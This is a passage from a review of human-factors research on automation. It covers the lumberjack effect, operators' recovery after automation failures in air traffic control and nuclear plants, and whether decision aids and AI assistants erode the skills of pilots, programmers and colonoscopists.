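| Higher-degree only | Higher-degree | Basis for comparison |
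| Lower-degree only | Lower-degree | Miss rate 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Higher-degree only | 23.6 seconds faster; miss rate 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | Miss rate 15 points higher |

Participants who had only highlighting were much more likely to miss the failure than those whose automation resolved conflicts itself. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite. The researchers suggested that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention. Someone who searches only the highlighted pairs will miss a conflict that isn't highlighted, however carefully they judge those pairs.

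Griffiths and colleagues used similar aids and found faster recovery with highlighting. The results may differ because their students experienced six failures and could learn that some conflicts went unmarked, whereas participants in the other experiment had no earlier failure to learn from. If so, which aid gives faster recovery depends on whether operators know from experience that the simpler one can fail. No experiment has yet varied the number of failures to test this.

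The results also show when it helps to add highlighting to automation that resolves conflicts. Let q be the chance that the highlighting fails too when the higher-degree automation fails. Compared with having no highlighting, the expected change in the miss rate, in percentage points, is

15 × q − 8 × (1 − q) = 23q − 8.

On these figures, highlighting reduces misses when q is below about 0.35, meaning that it still works in at least two-thirds of the cases in which the other system fails. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from a single failure in one experiment. Still, the two aids need independent sources of information, because they will tend to fail together if both use the same outdated flight plan.

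Operators could also have an independent way to check the automation. Bowden, Long and Loft tested this in *Reducing the costs of automation failure by providing voluntary automation checking tools* (2024). In a similar simulation, some participants could draw a line between two aircraft to check whether the aircraft would come too close. When the automation missed a conflict, participants with this tool intervened sooner than those without it, and they raised fewer false alarms.

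They were still slower than people who had the tool but had worked by hand throughout. Both groups began using the tool on the conflicting pair at about the same time, so the delay apparently came after they had noticed the aircraft. The researchers suggested that people with automation had to decide which source to believe, because the tool showed a conflict and the automation, which had been right until then, did not. In that case, only directing operators' attention to the right place would not remove all of the delay.

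### Weighing the gain against the cost

A designer who accepts the trade-off still has to decide how much automation to use. Onnasch and colleagues pointed to a rule that Sheridan and Parasuraman had published in 2000: compare the benefit of automation when it works with the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that an aid fails in a given case, its expected value per case is

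(1 − p) × gain when it works − p × loss when it fails.

Suppose a designer scores each level of automation relative to manual control, which scores zero. Highlighting gains four points for each conflict it handles correctly and loses 500 for each one it misses. Automatic resolution gains ten points but loses 5,000 when it fails, because the controller takes over later and more often fails to act in time. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts.

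| Probability of failure | Highlighting | Automatic resolution | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.0 | −40.1 | Manual control |
| 1 in 500 | 3.0 | 0.0 | Highlighting |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 5.0 | Automatic resolution |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.5 | Automatic resolution |

Highlighting is better than manual control if it fails less than once in 126 conflicts. Automatic resolution becomes the best choice when failures are rarer than one in 751. A higher degree of automation can therefore still be the better choice despite a greater loss after failures, but it must be more reliable.

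To be 95% confident that automatic resolution fails less than once in 751 conflicts, the designer would need to see about 2,250 conflicts in a row without a failure. Those conflicts would have to resemble the ones controllers will face.

The calculation above also assumes that both aids fail equally often. If highlighting uses a simpler calculation and fails less, each aid needs its own p. The designer should treat different kinds of failure separately. For the same total number of failures, an aid might be acceptable if most are visible shutdowns but unacceptable if most are silent.

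Meta-analysis can't supply the losses for such a calculation, because tau has no units. The 12.1-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured is more useful, but the harm it does depends on how much time is left. If a controller notices a missed conflict three minutes before the aircraft would come too close, the delay may do almost no harm. If she has 15 seconds left, it may use up nearly all of them. The designer therefore needs to know how often the extra delay would exceed the time available, which can't be worked out from an average over all failures.

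## Does the trade-off appear among professional crews in realistic simulators?

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments pooled by Onnasch and colleagues had tested anyone other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, whose expertise matched the task only partly or not at all. Of the other two, the icing experiment tested airline pilots, and the other tested air traffic controllers with a conflict-detection aid.

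Of these four, only the controllers' experiment provided a figure for return-to-manual performance, which was zero. Endsley has since noted that its 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with the aid when the aid was unreliable, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). There was therefore almost no evidence either way on whether professionals are worse at returning to manual control after using more highly automated systems. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for evidence in experiments that the Halden Reactor Project and its partners had already run in nuclear simulators.

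### A search for operators out of the loop

In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to 50% of reactor power and monitored it for deviations while the plant's systems were in a normal state. The operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so any tendency of high automation to put people out of the loop should have appeared here.

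Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, such as low SA, poor task performance and remarks in interviews. A process expert had also pressed a button when a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and when it recovered. The researchers picked out unusual results and experts filtered them, which left 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, compared with 127 in which they were in it. After experts had examined the 17 cases in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the performance decline they had expected was absent.

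The search had no comparison group with less automation. It also used a series of filters that could remove cases but not add them, so it may have missed crews that lost track of the plant without doing anything unusual. Operators who are new to a system may also watch it more carefully than they would after a year. The result is evidence that high automation does not routinely cause professional crews to lose track of the plant, but it provides little evidence about whether more automation makes recovery worse.

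### Two experiments on automated procedures

Nuclear operators follow written procedures for much of their work. A computerised procedure system shows the steps on a screen, and some designs also check conditions or carry out steps themselves. Two experiments from around 2002 varied how much of this work the computer did.

The first study used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (p < 0.014), and the degree of automation had no significant effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. But the study may have missed a drawback of automation. If each person worked in all three conditions, the published statistics imply only six participants. They worked alone and were free to ignore the procedure system.

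It is also unclear whether the participants were licensed operators. Jamieson and Skraaning list them as licensed operators in a table in their 2018 slides, but on another slide, about why the experiment found so little, they describe them as "mostly engineers rather than licensed operators". The second description is more likely to be right, because it is specific and the researchers offered it as a weakness of the experiment. The table uses identical wording for both experiments, so somebody may have copied it. Given this uncertainty, the experiment shouldn't count as evidence about licensed crews.

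The main evidence comes from the second experiment, which *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) analysed as a test of the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full simulator at Halden, once by hand and once with each of three degrees of automation.

Each run began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. The crew or the computer opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve had closed. One relief valve stayed open, so the automation couldn't continue, and the crew was supposed to shut off the stuck valve with a second valve, called a block valve. A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both used the relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve each time. Four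 variants of the scenario used different valves and disturbances, and the researchers assigned them to the conditions at random.

| Outcome as automation increased | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |
| Performance after the failure | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| SA | No significant effect | Higher |
| Workload | No significant effect | No significant effect |
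| Self-rated difficulty | – | Higher |

The lumberjack effect predicts that SA will fall as automation increases, so the rise in the second experiment is the most striking result. Jamieson and Skraaning put its size at 30% of the variation. That figure describes a straight-line trend across the four conditions. The test for any difference among the conditions gave a weaker result, with F = 2.68 and p = 0.05. The usual measure of effect size for such a test, partial eta squared, is

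(3 × F) / (3 × F + 63),

where 3 and 63 are the test's degrees of freedom. For SA this comes to 11%.

The operators' own ratings showed the opposite trend. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop. By the same measure, the effects were 41% for cooperation and 20% for the difficulties, both larger than the effect on SA.

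### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), argued that the experiment could not support Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusions. Their first objection was that the lumberjack effect concerns an aid that stops working or gives wrong advice, whereas in this experiment a valve in the plant stuck and the aid worked correctly. An aid that does more of the work might well help a crew manage such a fault.

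Jamieson and Skraaning replied that automation depends on the equipment it controls, and that the stuck valve did stop the procedure system. Endsley, who supports most of the other objections, agreed that many real automation failures are of this kind. But the system stopped because a condition for the next step was not met, which may have alerted the crew to the problem, and the crew did not have to notice a mistake by the system itself. The experiment therefore tests how crews cope with a system that stops for a good reason, not one that silently skips a step. In their 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves entered the experiment's task performance under routine performance and left return-to-manual performance blank.

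The measure of SA drew the sharpest criticism. After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight process parameters had been, from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the ratings partly reflected general knowledge of the plant. This second objection is weak because the same operators worked in every condition, so their general knowledge would have been much the same in each.

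The first point is harder to answer. Jamieson and Skraaning explained that Halden researchers had earlier tracked operators' eyes to see whether they looked at the important parts of the displays, and that these scores correlated moderately with a freeze-probe test of SA. The questionnaire was meant to measure the same thing more easily. But the correlation supports the eye-tracking measure, and only indirectly the questionnaire. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out things they did not know when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning countered that the valve caused trouble throughout, so operators kept updating their understanding of it. This makes the ratings more credible as a record of what operators eventually understood, but it doesn't show what they knew in the first minutes, when a poor takeover does its harm.

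Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged that they did not measure routine performance, so their experiment can't confirm or refute a trade-off. It could still have detected worse performance after a failure, which is the part of the trade-off that worries designers. The first experiment measured both routine performance and performance after a failure, but it tested too few people, and they were not operators, so it doesn't answer this objection well.

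Eight crews is also a very small sample, so a comparison between two conditions reaches significance only if the average difference is at least 0.84 standard deviations. Griffiths and colleagues found a delay of a little under half a standard deviation in students, and an effect of about that size could easily have been missed here. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They reported that this analysis had a power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of an assumed size. That is reassuring only if the assumed effect was no larger than the smallest one that matters for safety.

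Endsley pointed out that every crew met a stuck valve in all four runs and would hardly have been surprised after the first. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, which stops practice from favouring one of them but does not make the later runs surprising. More data from the same crews would not do so either. Counting only each crew's first run leaves eight runs, or about two per condition. However, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that crews varied widely in whether and when they thought of the block valve, even in later runs, so the task had not become trivial.

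In their ratings, the operators reported more difficulty with more automation, even though they performed no worse. Wickens and colleagues considered these ratings the most direct evidence in the study and thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played them down. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack effect concerns performance, not how operators feel about the automation, and that the ratings could reflect unfamiliarity or dislike. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, wanted to give the ratings more weight because experienced operators often know when a demand could exceed their capacity. The tendency to rate oneself by the outcome can't explain the reported difficulty, because the operators' performance hadn't suffered. The ratings are a reason to look harder for an effect on performance, but they can't substitute for finding one.

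### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to write *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023). They thought some researchers defined failure too narrowly, as a fault in the aid itself, and others too broadly, as anything the automation does that its user didn't expect. They proposed a classification, which Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out in full. Applied to the air traffic controller's conflict-detection software, its categories would look like this:

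- Elementary failure: the software crashes, or a programming error makes it miss conflicts.
- Systemic failure: the software works as designed but has an outdated flight plan.
- Breakdown of interaction: the software enters a mode in which it ignores climbing aircraft, and nothing on the screen shows this.
- Human or organisational slip: the controller sets the software up wrongly because her employer trained her badly.

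Skraaning's example of a systemic failure is Boeing's MCAS, which worked as designed but on unreliable input.

The two camps' definitions of failure overlap more than they seem to. Wickens and colleagues also count it as a failure when an aid doesn't tell the operator about a critical state, even if the cause lies outside the aid. A conflict missed because of an outdated flight plan would probably qualify under both definitions. The camps differ over cases in which the aid responds correctly to a fault elsewhere, as with the valve.

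In 2024 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published 15 commentaries on the proposal. Endsley objected that the classification mixes causes with consequences. For instance, it lists accidentally switching automation off as a human slip, although a badly designed interface may have caused it. She and Loft noted that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the categories. If they don't, the distinction matters little for predicting recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that this evidence was missing, but said they had meant the list to help researchers design realistic failures, not to predict how people would respond.

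Van Paassen (2024) argues that what matters to operators is whether they lose the automation's support, whatever the technical reason. Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors researchers should focus on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident.

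Loft criticised how laboratory experiments usually present automation failures, including in his own work, and nobody in the exchange defended the practice. Participants typically meet a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn how often an aid fails but not when. Controllers and pilots often know the conditions in which a system is unreliable. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much predictable failures would harm professionals, and be more accurate about failures that nobody could foresee.

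Endsley also disputed that a few null results could refute the lumberjack effect. In her view, more automation raises the probability of a poor recovery, depending on the task, the display, the training and the operator's other duties. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the model as published predicts a general effect of the degree of automation, and that its supporters should either show this effect in realistic settings or change the model. They have a point, because designers can't use a prediction if nobody has specified when it applies.

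Endsley's other evidence was a set of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which she classified as problems of SA or of being out of the loop. These cases show that professionals lose track of automated systems outside the laboratory, but not that a higher degree of automation makes this worse. The set leaves out flights on which crews recovered, and it includes no comparison with less automated aircraft.

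### Later experiments

*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. Two high degrees did best overall, one in which the computer acts with the operator's consent and one the paper calls "high automation". This fits the predicted gain from automation, but an overall ranking could hide a loss when the automation fails.

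In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had students carry out an emergency procedure with a computer that either waited for their consent or went ahead unless something exceptional came up. With the more automated version, students reacted about a fifth faster in a secondary task but reported more time pressure. Their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. The experiment offers some evidence about workload, but it can't settle a dispute about professional crews because the participants were novices working alone.

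Researchers at Halden have begun to study systemic failures directly. Skraaning described small experiments in which single operators run a simulated small modular reactor. In one type of scenario, the automation masks a fault in the plant, or keeps working toward its own goals without detecting the fault. The researchers first want to find out whether such failures harm performance, and then to test remedies. A separate group, prompted by the economic pressure to automate new reactors more heavily, presented *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025).

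### What a decisive test would need

Licensed crews would have to work with at least three versions of the same aid that differ only in their degree of automation, after enough practice to be familiar with it. The researchers would measure performance while the aid worked and after it failed. They would also need to test more than one kind of failure, such as an obvious stop in one group and a step skipped without warning in another, and report the results separately. Otherwise the two sides could again disagree about what the experiment had tested.

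Researchers would have to measure SA before or at the moment of failure by asking crews about current parameter values and the state of the aid. Freezing a full simulator to ask these questions interrupts the crew's work, so researchers might do it with only some crews and check whether the interruptions changed performance.

If each crew can meet only one unexpected failure, every condition needs its own crews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two degrees of automation, researchers would need 64 crews in each group, or 128 in all. Detecting a difference of a full standard deviation would still require 34 in all, and Halden had eight. Several plants could together reach such numbers by inserting the same failure into their crews' regular simulator training.

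The researchers should also decide beforehand how long a delay must be to matter, based on how much time crews at the plant have to respond. A null result would then be informative if it ruled out a delay of that length. Loft recommended Bayes factors, which express how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, including the hypothesis of no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the answer would depend on what the analyst believed at the start. The two sides could address this by agreeing on those starting assumptions, and on what counts as a failure, before testing begins.

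## Do partial decision aids help operators learn, or weaken their skills?

Partial decision aids do part of a decision, such as highlighting, diagnosing or recommending, and leave the rest to the operator. A one-day simulator experiment can show how well operators take over from such an aid, but not how years of using it affect their skills, or whether people who train with it from the start acquire those skills at all.

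Suppose a trainee air traffic controller practises with software that highlights converging aircraft, and she deals with 95 of every 100 conflicts. That figure shows little about what she has learned, because the software may have found most of the conflicts. To measure her learning, an instructor has to switch the software off and compare her with trainees who practised without it. Retention is whether controllers who could already find conflicts by hand when the software arrived can still do so. To measure that, a researcher has to test them without the aid before and after a period of using it, and preferably also test controllers who never had it.

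People in these tests know the aid is off, unlike people in experiments on recovery after a failure, so a poor result can't be due to surprise.

### The generation effect

People tend to remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In *The effects of linguistic relationships among paired associates on verbal self-generation*, 90 people went through 60 word pairs. They read the second word aloud in half of the pairs and worked it out from a clue in the other half, for instance that it was the opposite of the first word. They made more mistakes when they worked the word out, but later recognised more of those words, except where the clue was a rhyme. In *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, people who had produced words recognised 85% of them, compared with 76% for people who had only read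 them.

Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, cite a meta-analysis of 86 studies with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. (This is Ouhao Chen, not the Chen who proposed the transparency scheme.) According to *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning*, people also remember a problem's solution better if they found it themselves, and the advantage is larger after a longer delay.

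When software only highlights two converging aircraft, the trainee controller has to work out the turn herself. The generation effect predicts that she will then be more likely to know what to do when the software is off than if it had told her to turn an aircraft 20 degrees left. The prediction applies only to the part of the task that the aid leaves to her. Because the software finds the conflicts, highlighting should help her learn to resolve them but not to find them.

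The effect may be smaller at work than these experiments suggest. When the same person produces some items and reads others, she may pay less attention to the ones she reads. A meta-analysis described in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* found an effect about half as large when one group produced the items and another read them. An operator who always has the aid is much like someone in the reading group.

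With complex material, the effect can reverse. In experiments that Ouhao Chen and colleagues describe, novices learned geometric formulae better by producing them, but learned to use the formulae in problems better by studying worked solutions. More expert learners gained from producing the answers themselves. The researchers argue that a new kind of problem takes up so much of a novice's working memory that little is left for learning. A beginner might therefore learn more from an aid that shows her good solutions, and a trainee who knows the basics from one that leaves the choice to her.

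### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested how the form of an AI's advice affects learning. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient. Each question depended on one fact (for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat), and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with whatever help their condition provided, and the third without help.

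The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a participant achieved between the first question and the third:

learning = (final score − first score) / (1 − first score),

where the scores are the proportions of correct answers. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a learning score of 0.5. If a participant got worse, the researchers divided the loss by the first score instead.

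Each experiment compared one form of AI advice with two kinds of feedback that involved no AI. With the first kind, participants learned only whether their answer was right. With the second, they also got an explanation after answering.

| AI advice | Learning with the advice | Learning with right/wrong feedback | Learning with an explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
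| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of advice helped participants choose correctly at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than right/wrong feedback did. To use it, participants had to work out for themselves which meal the fact about avocados favoured.

People who chose first produced an answer before they saw the AI's, but they still learned no more than people who got right/wrong feedback. This is a problem for the simplest version of the generation argument. One explanation is that they then accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reason for it. If so, making operators commit to a decision before they see the advice won't be enough to teach them, because they have to use the information to reach the decision.

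The researchers did not randomly assign participants to receive either explanations alone or explanations with a recommendation, so the most important comparison for a designer relies on separate experiments. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers (217 of 251), while most in the third were paid (185 of 221), but the researchers repeated the third experiment with only volunteers and found the same pattern. The displays also differed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others.

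The simulated AI was always right, although the researchers told participants that it sometimes made mistakes. The median session lasted six minutes, which is far too short to show whether participants would remember the facts a month later. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking learned more from the explanations than those who did not (0.39 against 0.26), so some operators might gain much less than the average.

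Navigation aids provide a more direct comparison. Gajos and Mamykina describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues in which one aid showed people where they were on a map, and another also showed arrows indicating when to turn. People found their way equally well with both, but those without the arrows learned significantly more.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers as they learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

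The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, although with 26 people in each group the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant users also didn't finish significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, a typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, while a typical programmer with it ran into one. This fits Bainbridge's view that people build knowledge by using it and seeing whether it works. It is also a concern for companies that expect programmers to check AI-written code, since finding faults is a large part of that job.

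The groups may not have started out equal. Six programmers in the group without AI got full marks on a short test of related concepts beforehand, compared with three in the AI group. But the AI group was faster on a warm-up task, and adjusting for warm-up time hardly changed the result. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, nevertheless describes them as mostly junior.

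Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people using the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or fix most of their code, and the average quiz scores of the subgroups among them ranged from 24% to 39%. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and their subgroups averaged from 65% to 86%. The four who handed everything over to the assistant finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, compared with 23 for people without AI. But the seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and still averaged 65% on the quiz.

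Some people typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. This took longer but made no notable difference to their scores, so extra effort spent on copying doesn't produce learning.

Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the experiment shows that access reduced learning on average. It doesn't show that using the assistant differently, such as by asking for explanations, would have prevented the loss, because participants chose how to use it. A programmer who is curious about Trio will probably ask more questions and learn more whatever tools she has. The subgroups also had only two to seven people each.

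### Trials in which AI helped or did no harm

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this study with other trials that randomly assigned people access to AI and let them decide how to use it. The results are mixed. In a 2025 trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT improved the essays people wrote but had no detectable effect on how much they knew afterwards. In a set of trials from 2026, with 1,222 participants in total, people who had received AI help did worse without it later, by about 0.42 standard deviations.

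Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that, among 211 people who took supervised tests, access to an AI assistant raised scores on tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

The results of these trials may differ because participants asked for different kinds of help. Contractor and Reyes found gains mostly among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while people who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. These findings and the similar one about programmers share a weakness, which is that participants chose their own way of working.

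In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, the researchers decided which form of advice people saw. The results agree with the patterns found when people chose their own form of help, which makes it more likely that the form itself matters and not just the kind of person who asks for it. But remembering a fact about avocados is very different from learning to program, and neither is much like running a power plant.

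### Hand control and thinking in airline pilots

Skills may fade at different rates. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested pilots who had trained to proficiency on instruments and then not flown for four months. The pilots kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, track their position and do mental calculations.

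Airline pilots fly regularly but may lack practice at the parts of flying that automation does for them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. To examine hand control, the study compared flying on autopilot with flying by hand, either following the flight director's recommendations or using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying by hand with just the basic instruments at work.

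The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. As they approached the airport area, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots with the autopilot on, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15% when flying by hand without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with so few pilots, a real decline could have gone undetected.

One result suggests a problem with the automation rather than with the pilots' manual skills. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic thrust but only 6% with neither. If they had simply forgotten how to fly, they should have done worse with less help. They may not have understood how the automatic thrust behaves when a person is flying the rest of the aircraft, the kind of gap in understanding that Sarter and Woods had found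 on the 737.

To test the thinking part of flying, the researchers took away the flight management computer and had pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon correctly, but the pilots missed 16% of their assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they hand-flew the computer's route to the airport area, their altitude errors averaged under 1,000 feet. An error of several thousand feet seems more likely to come from losing track of when to descend than from clumsy handling.

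Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then introduced three failures, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognizing failures than with controlling the aircraft by hand.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about. While scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when following the flight director and 7% with neither. Performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much pilots' minds wandered when the automation was on. The researchers therefore suggested that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, for example by checking its calculations in their heads.

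This is plausible, but the study tested each pilot at only one point in his career and had no comparison group that flew without automation. It therefore can't show how well the pilots once did the tasks they now did poorly, or what caused any decline. Pilots who pay close attention may also have been better navigators all along. The navigation computer does a whole task once programmed, so the results are more relevant to automation that carries out tasks than to partial aids. The flight director is the partial aid in this study, and pilots who had flown with one for most of their careers could still fly without it.

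### Finding polyps without AI

Highlighting aids are now common in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. As she watches the video, AI draws a box around anything that might be a polyp, and she decides what it is and what to do. Because the AI helps only with detection, that is the skill that may weaken.

Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known result in 2025, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* They measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards. If the patients in both periods were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17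 after AI was introduced.

The main doubt is whether the patients in the two periods were similar. They were not randomly assigned to the periods, and the mix of patients may have changed with the season or for other reasons. Once AI was available, a different kind of patient may also have been examined without it. After the researchers adjusted for the recorded differences, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 means no difference).

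Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

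| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but it had no clear effect on their learning. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the rate at which this group found polyps afterwards was almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). The unadjusted rate was higher, but the three doctors who had found polyps most often at the start performed most of the examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' performance did not improve with the AI or measurably decline.

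These null results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the odds ratio went as low as 0.76, so a true fall in detection from 28% to about 23% is still possible. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase also came about 17 months after the first on average, and ordinary practice in between might have improved their detection and hidden a loss caused by the AI.

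The two studies also asked different questions. The Polish doctors were using AI in some examinations but not others during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor with that habit might search less in her next examination without AI, then return to her old way of searching once she knows that no box will appear. On this account she hasn't lost the skill, but her reduced searching would still affect patients examined in the meantime.

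A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, also described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding them improved faster. As in Norway, though, the doctors may have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

### From highlighting to acting

The generation effect roughly predicts that people learn less as the degree of automation increases, learning the most from highlighting and the least from automation that acts. Researchers have directly tested only parts of this order.

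| Comparison | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation or no help before choosing | Explanation taught more | Direct test, on nutrition facts |
| Recommendation with explanation, or no help | No difference in learning | Direct test, on nutrition facts |
| Map with or without turn arrows | People learned more without arrows | Direct test, on finding a route |
| Explanation alone, or with a recommendation | Explanation alone taught more | Inferred from separate experiments |
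| Asking AI for explanations or for solutions | Better scores with explanations | Participants chose for themselves |
| Highlighting or no aid, in trained doctors | One study found a loss, two did not | Before-and-after studies |
| Highlighting or recommending | Highlighting should teach more | Predicted, not tested in these studies |
| Recommending or acting | Recommending should teach more | Predicted, not tested in these studies |

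The direct tests support one fairly narrow claim, that people learn more when they have to use information to make a decision than when they are also given the decision. This is a reason to doubt that just adding an explanation to a recommendation helps operators learn, because they can follow the recommendation and skip the explanation.

A designer can leave recommendations out of a trainee's decision aid with little downside. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, explanations alone improved people's immediate choices at least as much as explanations with a recommendation did, so participants didn't have to sacrifice accuracy to learn. The downside would be greater in fast work, as in the box task, where students lost time by making plans alongside the computer's. It would also be greater if the explanation revealed less of the answer. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" nearly answers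 the question, and few explanations of a conflict between two aircraft would be as easy to use.

For people who are already skilled, the choice of aid may matter less than which tasks they still do without it. The pilots kept the skills they still used in some form on most flights, but struggled with those the computer had taken over completely. Pilots tend to practise flying by hand when they turn the autopilot off, so an airline could also schedule practice in navigation and in recognising failed instruments. A hospital could have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI and track how many adenomas they find, which would also reveal a decline before it affected many patients.

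## Do the findings hold for drivers and for people who supervise AI systems?

An airline pilot trains for each type of aircraft and follows written procedures. Someone who buys a car with automatic steering may get no training in it, and she has no procedure for when to check the road and a phone within reach. A person who asks an AI system for a contract in the morning and a computer program in the afternoon also has no set procedure to follow, and the system may be good at one task and poor at the other.

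Drivers also have less time than pilots to diagnose a problem and take over. Ben Morrison, a psychologist at Macquarie University who studies both groups, says a pilot may have several minutes, whereas a driver has seconds (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). But most drivers still steer by hand on some trips, so they get practice that the crew of a highly automated plant lacks. Findings from control rooms could therefore understate the problem for drivers in some ways and overstate it in others.

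### Cars the driver must watch, and cars that ask for help

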